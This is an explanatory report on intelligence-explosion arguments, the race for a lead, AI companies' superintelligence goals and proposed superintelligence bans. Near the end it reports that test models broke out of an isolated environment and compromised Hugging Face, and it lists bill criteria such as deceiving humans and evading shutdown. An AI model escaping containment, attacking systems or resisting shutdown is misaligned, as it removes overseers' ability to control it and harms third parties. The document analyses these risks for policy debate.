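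Growth can be faster than any exponential and still stay finite at every date. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It would eventually overtake any exponential curve but never reach infinity. The standard equation excludes this possibility because its faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a vertical asymptote. Once generation times have a lower limit, however, this kind of growth becomes the normal result whenever each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

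If each trip brings one doubling and takes at least three months, growth in the *r* = 1.2 column would follow the original formula up to the eleventh doubling, which takes three months. From then on, growth would be exponential, at sixteenfold a year. By the date when the original formula reaches infinity, software would still have improved more than a hundred-thousandfold.

Ord thinks progress could plausibly start as an exponential driven by human research, then become faster than exponential while AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time stops falling, progress would be exponential again, but at machine speed, until it levels off as the software approaches some limit. The loop could therefore produce sustained exponential growth if each cycle brings the same percentage gain in roughly the same time. This requires research effort to keep pace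 with the difficulty of the problems, so the question about *r* remains.

His analysis also implies that explosions are harder to detect. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on what happens at every later level of ability, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. An *r* above 1 today is evidence that growth will speed up for a while, but it is much weaker evidence about how far the speed-up will go.

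### What AI contributes to research now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

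Even if coding did become eight times faster, research as a whole wouldn't, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Anthropic has already run into one, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

In a March 2026 poll, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how their output using Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

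Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These gains depend on how inefficient the original code was, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times faster.

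The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude seems to be getting better at noticing poor directions, but the test doesn't show that it chooses directions as well as a good researcher.

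In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic rated it using its own models. The figure probably comes from a catalogue described by Tadepalli, which divides the company's work into 378 kinds of task and weights each by the staff time it takes. Anthropic has published only the overall shares, so nobody outside the company can check which tasks Claude leads or how hard they are.

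These numbers measure how much of the work AI does, but whether an explosion happens depends on how much that speeds up the next improvement. The faster rise that METR found in Anthropic's capability index is more relevant, but it can't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. This number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast while the number is still below 1, for instance because a company has bought more chips. Growth would also speed up during Ord's second phase, as AI took over more of the work, even if the loop later proved too weak to sustain itself.

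### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop's strength directly. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, which is *r* and which they put at about 1;
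- how much research effort increases when models become more capable;
- how much more capable models become when software improves, which they put at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of growth on a natural logarithmic scale.

They calculate that for the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Nobody has properly measured how much each point actually raises it.

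Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, the gain is about 9% a point. At the threshold of 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. The researchers conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

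Their use of the fourfold figure is generous, because staff probably overestimated the gain and human labour is only one part of research effort. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they cite another estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, and the 9% gain would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher. Their conclusion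 is reasonable given the available numbers, but one better measurement could reverse it.

In a separate, economic loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which help to produce better AI. This could speed up progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so on its own, but building the necessary factories and power stations would take time. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and note that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

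Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to ASI, because it could be confined to a few abilities, as in Chalmers's example of programming. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in work that is easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Some narrow improvements would also reach a limit. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. A narrow acceleration could still spread if it produced a method for learning new skills from little data, since that would help in almost every field.

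## From reaching AGI to continued improvement: the race argument and the companies' goals

If AI systems can speed up AI research, the first developer to reach AGI has a strong reason to keep going, and its rivals have reason to fear falling far behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this reasoning to make the case for a national race in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that progress won't stop at the human level, that automated research will make it much faster, and that even a short lead could then decide which countries dominate the world. Several company leaders now also describe AGI as a step toward superintelligence, though some of them reject the idea of a race.

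### From human level to superhuman in a year

In the essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner uses AlphaGo to support his claim that progress will continue. The program learned from human games, then played against itself and soon found moves that no person would have made. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo is weak evidence about work that, unlike Go, has no clear result. Genewein and colleagues support the claim better by giving reasons to doubt that AI would stop exactly at the human level.

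Aschenbrenner bases his claim about speed on the number of chips. He expected those available by about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, each soon working at ten times human speed or more. A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers at the time. The AI systems wouldn't have to be good at robotics or medicine, because an AI researcher's job consists of reading papers, thinking of ideas, testing them on a computer and interpreting the results. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple, such as the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

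Algorithms had been getting more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Ten years at that rate gives five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could make that decade of progress in a year or less, and he compares the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Research would have to go ten times faster with a million times as much effort. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so each doubling would only have to make research about 12% faster. The harder part is keeping up the pace as improvements become more difficult to find. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while a leading company's research effort grew perhaps tenfold, which implies returns to research (*r*) of about 2. Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1. Aschenbrenner's figure is probably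 too high, because he counts people and leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments.

His fallback argument doesn't depend on such high returns. Suppose a country raised its science spending from 1% to 20% of its national income. In standard growth models, its economy would grow much faster for decades before returning to its old growth rate. A millionfold increase in research effort could likewise bring several orders of magnitude of progress before diminishing returns slowed it. This is the most convincing part of his case because it requires only one very large boost and no chain reaction.

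Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power the most important obstacle, but he argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. Like Eth and Davidson, he expects fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments to save computing power. Colleagues at AI companies estimate the saving on most projects at a factor of three to ten.

The best objection Aschenbrenner reports came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the frontier progress. If extra researchers mattered so much, the academics should contribute more, so Bradbury concludes that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Aschenbrenner replies that most of the academics worked on other subjects until recently and don't know what the companies have learned. Both explanations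 are plausible, and the comparison can't separate them because academics lack both computing power and inside knowledge.

Some of the dates in his schedule have already arrived. In his slower scenario, AI makes the work 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026–27, at least three times faster in 2027–28, and ten times faster in 2028–29, which leads to superintelligence. METR found that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This roughly fits the start of the schedule, although AI assistance may explain only some of the speedup. The finding is weak evidence for the tenfold stage, when the shortage of computing power and the last tasks that need people would matter much more.

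### What a lead of months is worth

In a later essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the usual speed. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 or 30, but a lead of three months would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal even 20 years, technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual. His claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive depends on a rapid intelligence explosion.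 Without one, he mostly speaks of leads of a year or more.

The condition matters because of how leads behave under different kinds of growth. If two developers follow the same exponential curve, the leader's ability is always the same multiple of the follower's:

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the leader is ahead by a factor of two and still will be in five years. The ratio widens only if growth is faster than exponential, and it narrows if growth is slower. In the next table, the follower is four months behind and the first doubling always takes four months.

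| Months since the leader started | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 5.3 | 1.33 |
| 14 | 2 | 14 | 1.29 |

The values in the accelerating column would reach infinity in month 16, so no real developer could sustain that growth for long. If progress levelled off at a ceiling, the ratio would fall to 1.

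The gap between the leader and the follower can grow even if the ratio between them stays constant. If the leader has a 16-hour time horizon and the follower has an eight-hour one, the gap is eight hours. A year and three doublings later, their horizons are 128 and 64 hours, so the gap is 64 hours. But the leader still reaches each new ability only four months before the follower does. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use one of those abilities within four months to stop its rival from catching up. Hacking the rival's data centres might be quick enough, but building a fleet of drones probably wouldn't be.

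By Aschenbrenner's own numbers, even an intelligence explosion might give only a temporary advantage. If algorithms improved at a steady rate, by a factor of 100,000 over twelve months, a rival following the same path four months behind would trail by a factor of about 46 for most of that year. If the leader's progress then levelled off, the rival would catch up four months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

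The lag can also change, and the same lag leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In 2024, Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large seemed to be in GPT-4's class but had come out more than a year later. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a model with a one-year lead can complete tasks about 3.6 times as long as its rival can. At a doubling time of four months, it can complete tasks eight times as long.

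He also gave several reasons why a follower might catch up. Google seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. In one decade, China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected better algorithms to give American labs the equivalent of a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, which is a lead of one or two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. But he thought Chinese spies could easily steal the methods, since someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call.

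### What the winner would do next

The essayist Gwern challenges supporters of a race, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, to explain what they would do after winning it. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China then knows that AGI is possible, has some idea of how to build it, and has every reason to hurry. Gwern considers what the United States could do in the meantime:

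- hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale;
- persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, and enforce the ban with air strikes;
- share the technology with China or license it;
- do nothing special and enjoy fast economic growth until China catches up.

The more forceful options risk a war, and the others leave China with AGI. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easier stopgap. Asking the AGI for a plan doesn't solve the problem if its owners would refuse to carry out any plan that would work. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow before the Soviet Union could build up a nuclear arsenal. Gwern says this plan could, at least in theory, have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but was never going to happen.

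Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer its rivals a deal once it is clearly going to win the race. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who can build such systems. He models this on nuclear policy, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not developing weapons.

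The deal depends on the rivals accepting that they have lost. If the leader is ahead by only a constant factor of two, the rivals might reasonably prefer to keep going. Aschenbrenner warns that countries will be tempted to attack a rival's computing clusters before that rival pulls too far ahead. He also rejects an early treaty because a country could break it and race to superintelligence. A later agreement would face the same danger unless the leader had the power to enforce it. Superintelligence would provide that power if it brought the military dominance he expects, so his answer to Gwern depends on the same disputed premise as the rest of his argument.

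The nuclear precedent isn't very reassuring either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would let the leader use some of that time to work on safety. A developer two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion and still be ahead, but a developer two months ahead couldn't. This is a good reason to prefer a long lead, but it doesn't show that racing is the way to get one. Gwern worries that a public American victory would push China into a race it had not seriously joined, which could shrink the lead.

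### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI's charter names AGI as its goal. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense, and TIME reported that OpenAI was beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence. OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025) still describes the company's work as a path toward AGI, while its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces its proposals with the words "As we move toward superintelligence".

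Altman has suggested two very different tests for superintelligence. In September 2025, he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that AI would start to feel like superintelligence when it could make scientific discoveries that humans couldn't make alone, as Fortune (2025) reported. On the Big Technology Podcast, he proposed that a system is superintelligent when it would do better than any person, even one assisted by AI, as American president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. He also suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*.

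OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 uses a similar comparison group. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that the paper defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have help from AI. Goldman (2026), covering the same paper, mentions only outperforming the smartest humans. The omission matters because an AI that beats unaided experts might still do worse than an expert who uses it.

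Narayanan and Kapoor recommended this comparison. If the person's assistant is the system itself, the test becomes whether the person adds anything. People no longer add much in chess, but a chess game has a clear result, whereas voters disagree about whether a president did a good job. Being answerable to those voters is also part of the job. The laboratory is the easiest of Altman's three examples to test, although it could still take years to find out whether the research had been worthwhile.

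Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Fortune (2025) describes the company's purpose as creating superintelligence and making sure it remains controllable. That description doesn't specify how capable a system would have to be to count as superintelligence.

Mark Zuckerberg's open letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) sets out Meta's goal of using superintelligence to empower individuals rather than to replace large parts of society. In *Meta's superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*, Brodsky describes an assistant in devices such as smart glasses that would manage information and anticipate what its user needs. Such an assistant could be very useful without meeting the definition of superintelligence Zuckerberg has given elsewhere, which is surpassing human intelligence "in every way". The letter is mostly about who should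 benefit from the technology, and implies little about how capable it has to be.

In *Mark Zuckerberg is out of ideas*, Dave Karpf (2025) argues that "superintelligence" is just a rebranding of AGI, which he suggests had begun to look like an old promise after OpenAI had spent a decade promoting it. His criticism of the letter is fair, because the letter never clearly separates the two terms. It applies much less to the technical definitions, which put ASI far above AGI.

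In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that superintelligence was arriving. He wrote that the remaining gaps before models "greatly surpass humanity in every field" were now in specialised know-how, technical "plumbing" and experimentation rather than intelligence, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. He expected AI to vastly outperform the best humans, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

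Wang was responding to a mathematician at Anthropic who claimed on 21 November to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Raj (2026) notes in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Outlook India calls the hypothesis unsolved and describes a smaller result, in which an unreleased version of Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined that result, which also has a formally verifiable proof.

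According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang argued that AI should soon be able to do AI research unaided because it is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself.

Even if the proof is correct, this conclusion doesn't follow. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but much of AI research depends on judgement, and METR found models weaker at that. A mathematician also took part in the claimed proof. Wang treats experimentation as a remaining detail, but it may be the part of AI research that extra intelligence speeds up least.

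Microsoft has the most unusual goal. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, treats AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it. He says his team will instead build systems that focus on particular problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. His main example is Microsoft's medical diagnosis system, which solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, while human doctors solved at most about 20%.

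A medical system like this is superhuman in one field, so it doesn't meet Suleyman's own general definition, although "medical superintelligence" would fit Bostrom's narrower kind of label. Suleyman thinks narrower systems would be easier to contain, which is plausible. But he also promises everyone a companion that helps them learn, work and cope with daily life, and it is hard to see how a system that does all this could be narrow.

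The next table applies these goals to the three example systems.

| Test or goal | System A: superhuman in one field | System B: a leading model of late 2026 | System C: a million fast human-level copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2025: discoveries people can't make alone | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Altman, podcast: better than any person with AI help in three top jobs | No | No | Only with exceptional copies |
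| Zuckerberg: surpasses human intelligence in every way | No | No | Probably not |
| Wang: greatly surpasses humanity in every field | No | No | Only with exceptional copies |
| Suleyman: superhuman in a chosen field | Yes | In some fields | In some fields |

Altman's 2025 test is easy to pass. AlphaFold has predicted far more protein shapes than people could have worked out by hand, so System A might already pass. If the Riemann proof holds up, a leading model may have contributed to a discovery that people had failed to make for more than a century. Neither achievement comes close to passing his later test. System C could supply enough labour to run a large laboratory, but if its copies have only median ability, a brilliant scientist directing them would probably do better than the copies would alone.

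### When the goal is a rate of improvement

In his remark about AGI whooshing by, Altman treats AGI as one stage in continuing progress. Fletcher and Khan read Microsoft's position similarly, as making AGI a stage on the way to something else. OpenAI's policy paper also describes continuing progress, from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and eventually to projects that take months. A company that thinks this way is trying to keep its systems improving and expects them to pass AGI along the way.

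A company's goal affects what it builds first. If the goal is to outperform people at most paid work, the company has to build systems for law, accounting, teaching and many other jobs. If the goal is fast improvement, automating AI research comes first, because better research should help with everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Aschenbrenner likewise sets aside robotics and most of the economy and concentrates on the work of AI researchers.

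A company with this goal can also justify buying computing power before it has customers for it, since more experiments and larger training runs are always useful. Meta planned two multi-gigawatt data centres, Prometheus and Hyperion, to train large models on the way to superintelligence. But the evidence that companies buy ahead of demand is mixed. At OpenAI's data-centre site in Texas in September 2025, Altman said that everything the company was building still wouldn't be enough to serve ChatGPT's users. The same chips can run experiments or answer customers' questions, so the size of a data centre doesn't show its owner's goal. The share of computing power that goes to research would be better evidence.

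Constant improvement is awkward to write into a contract because it has no completion point. The terms of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI once relied on AGI as such a point, after which Microsoft was to lose access to OpenAI's technology. Leaked documents tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan point out that a threshold like this can reward delay and vagueness even when the technology hasn't changed. OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from disputing that declaration.

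Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in late 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence* explains that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those that came after AGI. The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own, and it announced its superintelligence team soon afterwards. According to Brockman, the AGI trigger was no longer in place by September 2026, which makes sense if neither company expects AGI to arrive at a clear moment.

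Safety work also changes when a company keeps building successors, because it has to test each new system instead of thoroughly testing just one. Suleyman writes that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity". If each of fifty successors had an independent 1% chance of a serious safety failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 39%.

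Two parts of Aschenbrenner's argument suggest that the real risks could rise from one successor to the next. He expects AI to be far above human level at easier skills such as coding by the time it can do every part of a researcher's job, so even the first fully automated researcher would be hard to supervise. He also thinks a company would save time during an intelligence explosion by doing only one or two large training runs, each combining several orders of magnitude of improvement. Safety tests on one model would then be a poor guide to the safety of the next.

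### Proposals to slow the pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate on the same problem. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

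The risk of losing a lead helps to explain why that was the only commitment Anthropic made unilaterally. A developer can let in outside evaluators without losing much speed. But if a developer with a four-month lead stopped for four months and its rival didn't, it would lose the whole lead. If both doubled their doubling times on the same day, the leader would stay ahead by the same factor, the follower's lag would grow from four months to eight, and everyone would have more time for safety work. It is difficult, though, to make sure that rivals really do slow down.

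Suleyman recognises this difficulty and warns that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. He rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but Microsoft's position is less clear. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted his new team as a sign that the company wanted to catch up in an expensive and crowded race.

Wang also rejected the idea that the industry has no choice, calling it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, and opposed any "handover" of society to AI. As evidence that leaders can make a difference, he pointed out that Meta had delayed launching its Muse model for months and had helped lead the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House.

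According to Wang, Zuckerberg proposes that all AI companies, including Meta, devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. This would directly limit the experiments that automated researchers need. It also suits Meta, which already has an enormous number of users.

Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's computing power would slow it less than it seems, because the total keeps growing. If a company cut research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, its researchers would have a fifth as much as before. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the company's own stock grew at that rate, its researchers would have as much computing power as before the cut after about 16 months. To slow research for longer, companies would have to keep lowering the share or agree to limit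 the total computing power they use for research. Outsiders would also need a way to distinguish research from serving customers, which is difficult when serving customers produces data that helps to train the next model.

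## Superintelligence in law and petitions

The limits that Amodei and Zuckerberg proposed would depend on companies agreeing to them. Other people want governments to ban superintelligence, so they have to define it. President Trump has promised to encourage "superintelligence", but he means something much broader than what its opponents want to ban.

### The Future of Life Institute's petition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from new technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that people can develop such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

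This definition is close to the top row of the Levels of AGI grid but stricter, because "significantly" requires a clear margin. "Essentially all" allows a few gaps, like Bostrom's "virtually all". "All humans" is ambiguous, since it could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The second reading would set a higher bar than Genewein and colleagues' standard of large groups of experts.

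The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. For all of them to sign it, the text had to omit most of the details, including who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would establish that scientists agreed, and whether public support would mean an opinion poll or a referendum.

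One objection is that the safety condition is circular, because the only conclusive evidence that a superintelligence is safe might come from building one. Supporters can reply that engineers must show that a nuclear reactor's design is safe before anyone builds it, and that researchers could learn a lot from weaker AI systems. The comparison with reactors is limited, because engineers have a well-tested theory of how reactors behave and nobody has one for AI far beyond present systems. Still, if scientists could never agree that superintelligence was safe, that would be a fairly good reason not to build it.

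Another objection is that countries that obeyed the prohibition would fall behind any that didn't. The statement isn't limited to one country, but it includes no plan for getting rival countries to agree or for checking that they comply. That omission would be serious in a policy, but it matters less in a petition, whose main purpose is to show how many people want a policy.

### The Sanders and Casar bills

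A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York cites the institute's statement. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed banning superintelligence itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

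The bill's sponsors have defined superintelligence in several ways. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September with a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The 23 September release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, used a different definition. Casar gave another in remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

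| Version | Test of ability | Test of danger or control |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow governments, or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds humans across most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
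| Casar's remarks | None | Too powerful for humans to control or turn off |

The bill's text is closest to the 23 September version. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) describes the bill's two tests as whether a system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and whether it can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A system needs to meet only one of the tests to be covered.

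The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" is important because banning systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks would ban AGI. Even the later wording sets a far lower bar than the petition, since it requires no particular margin and "most domains" could mean just over half. In the earlier 100-task example, the system was better than every human on 55 tasks but worse than a median skilled adult on three. It would meet the bill's test of ability whichever humans it was compared with, but would fall far short of the institute's definition. The bill would therefore ban some systems that nearly every researcher would call AGI at most.

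Casar's spoken definition does not depend on intelligence. A self-copying computer worm can be practically impossible to turn off without being intelligent. Good's docile ultraintelligent machine would be legal if the ban depended only on control, but the bill would ban it. Supporters of a similar ban in Britain also emphasise control. Pinsent Masons quotes one lawmaker there who compared superintelligent AI to "a rogue power station stationed inside our data centres".

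The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands and making unauthorised cyberattacks. Casar has also stressed recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

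These characteristics could make the ban apply to AI that already exists. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is an unauthorised cyberattack on any reading. The phrase "deceive humans" could cover even more systems, since any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive. A court or the new regulator would have to decide how much deception was enough for the ban to apply.

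### The pause and the penalties

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which it generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy any they hadn't already released. An already released chatbot could apparently stay on the market unchanged.

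The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. A president who opposed the law could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing the finished system. Executive Order 14409, which sets out the Trump administration's current policy, rules out mandatory licensing of this kind.

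Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who didn't make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property, and the government could force it to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The ban also covers acquiring and distributing a superintelligence. HK01 reports that it covers funding one too, so an investor could be liable.

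Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. How much a ban would sacrifice depends on how it defines the AI it covers. The petition's wording would leave every present system legal, including medical programs and general models, so it would sacrifice only what a true superintelligence could add. The bill could stop the next ordinary improvement in a general model. ITIF's objection is therefore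 much stronger against the bill than against the petition. Casar, however, says he wants AI to produce medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI.

People in the technology industry and elsewhere have told Casar that the United States shouldn't pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use tools such as export controls, but the American pause would start immediately. That would show other countries that the United States was serious, but American negotiators could no longer offer to pause in exchange for a Chinese pause.

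The bill was still in committee in early November. Democrats then won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original backers, called for action on the first day of the new session. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. They would also need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

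### An earlier bill to test for superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already put a definition of artificial superintelligence into a bill in 2025. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the definition includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. The Sanders and Casar definition does not require this, so a system that answered questions brilliantly but never acted on its own could still meet that definition's test of ability.

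Autonomy is a useful addition because a system that can pursue a plan for months is harder to supervise than one that waits for instructions. But it should cover only autonomy at difficult work, since a spam filter can also run for years without help.

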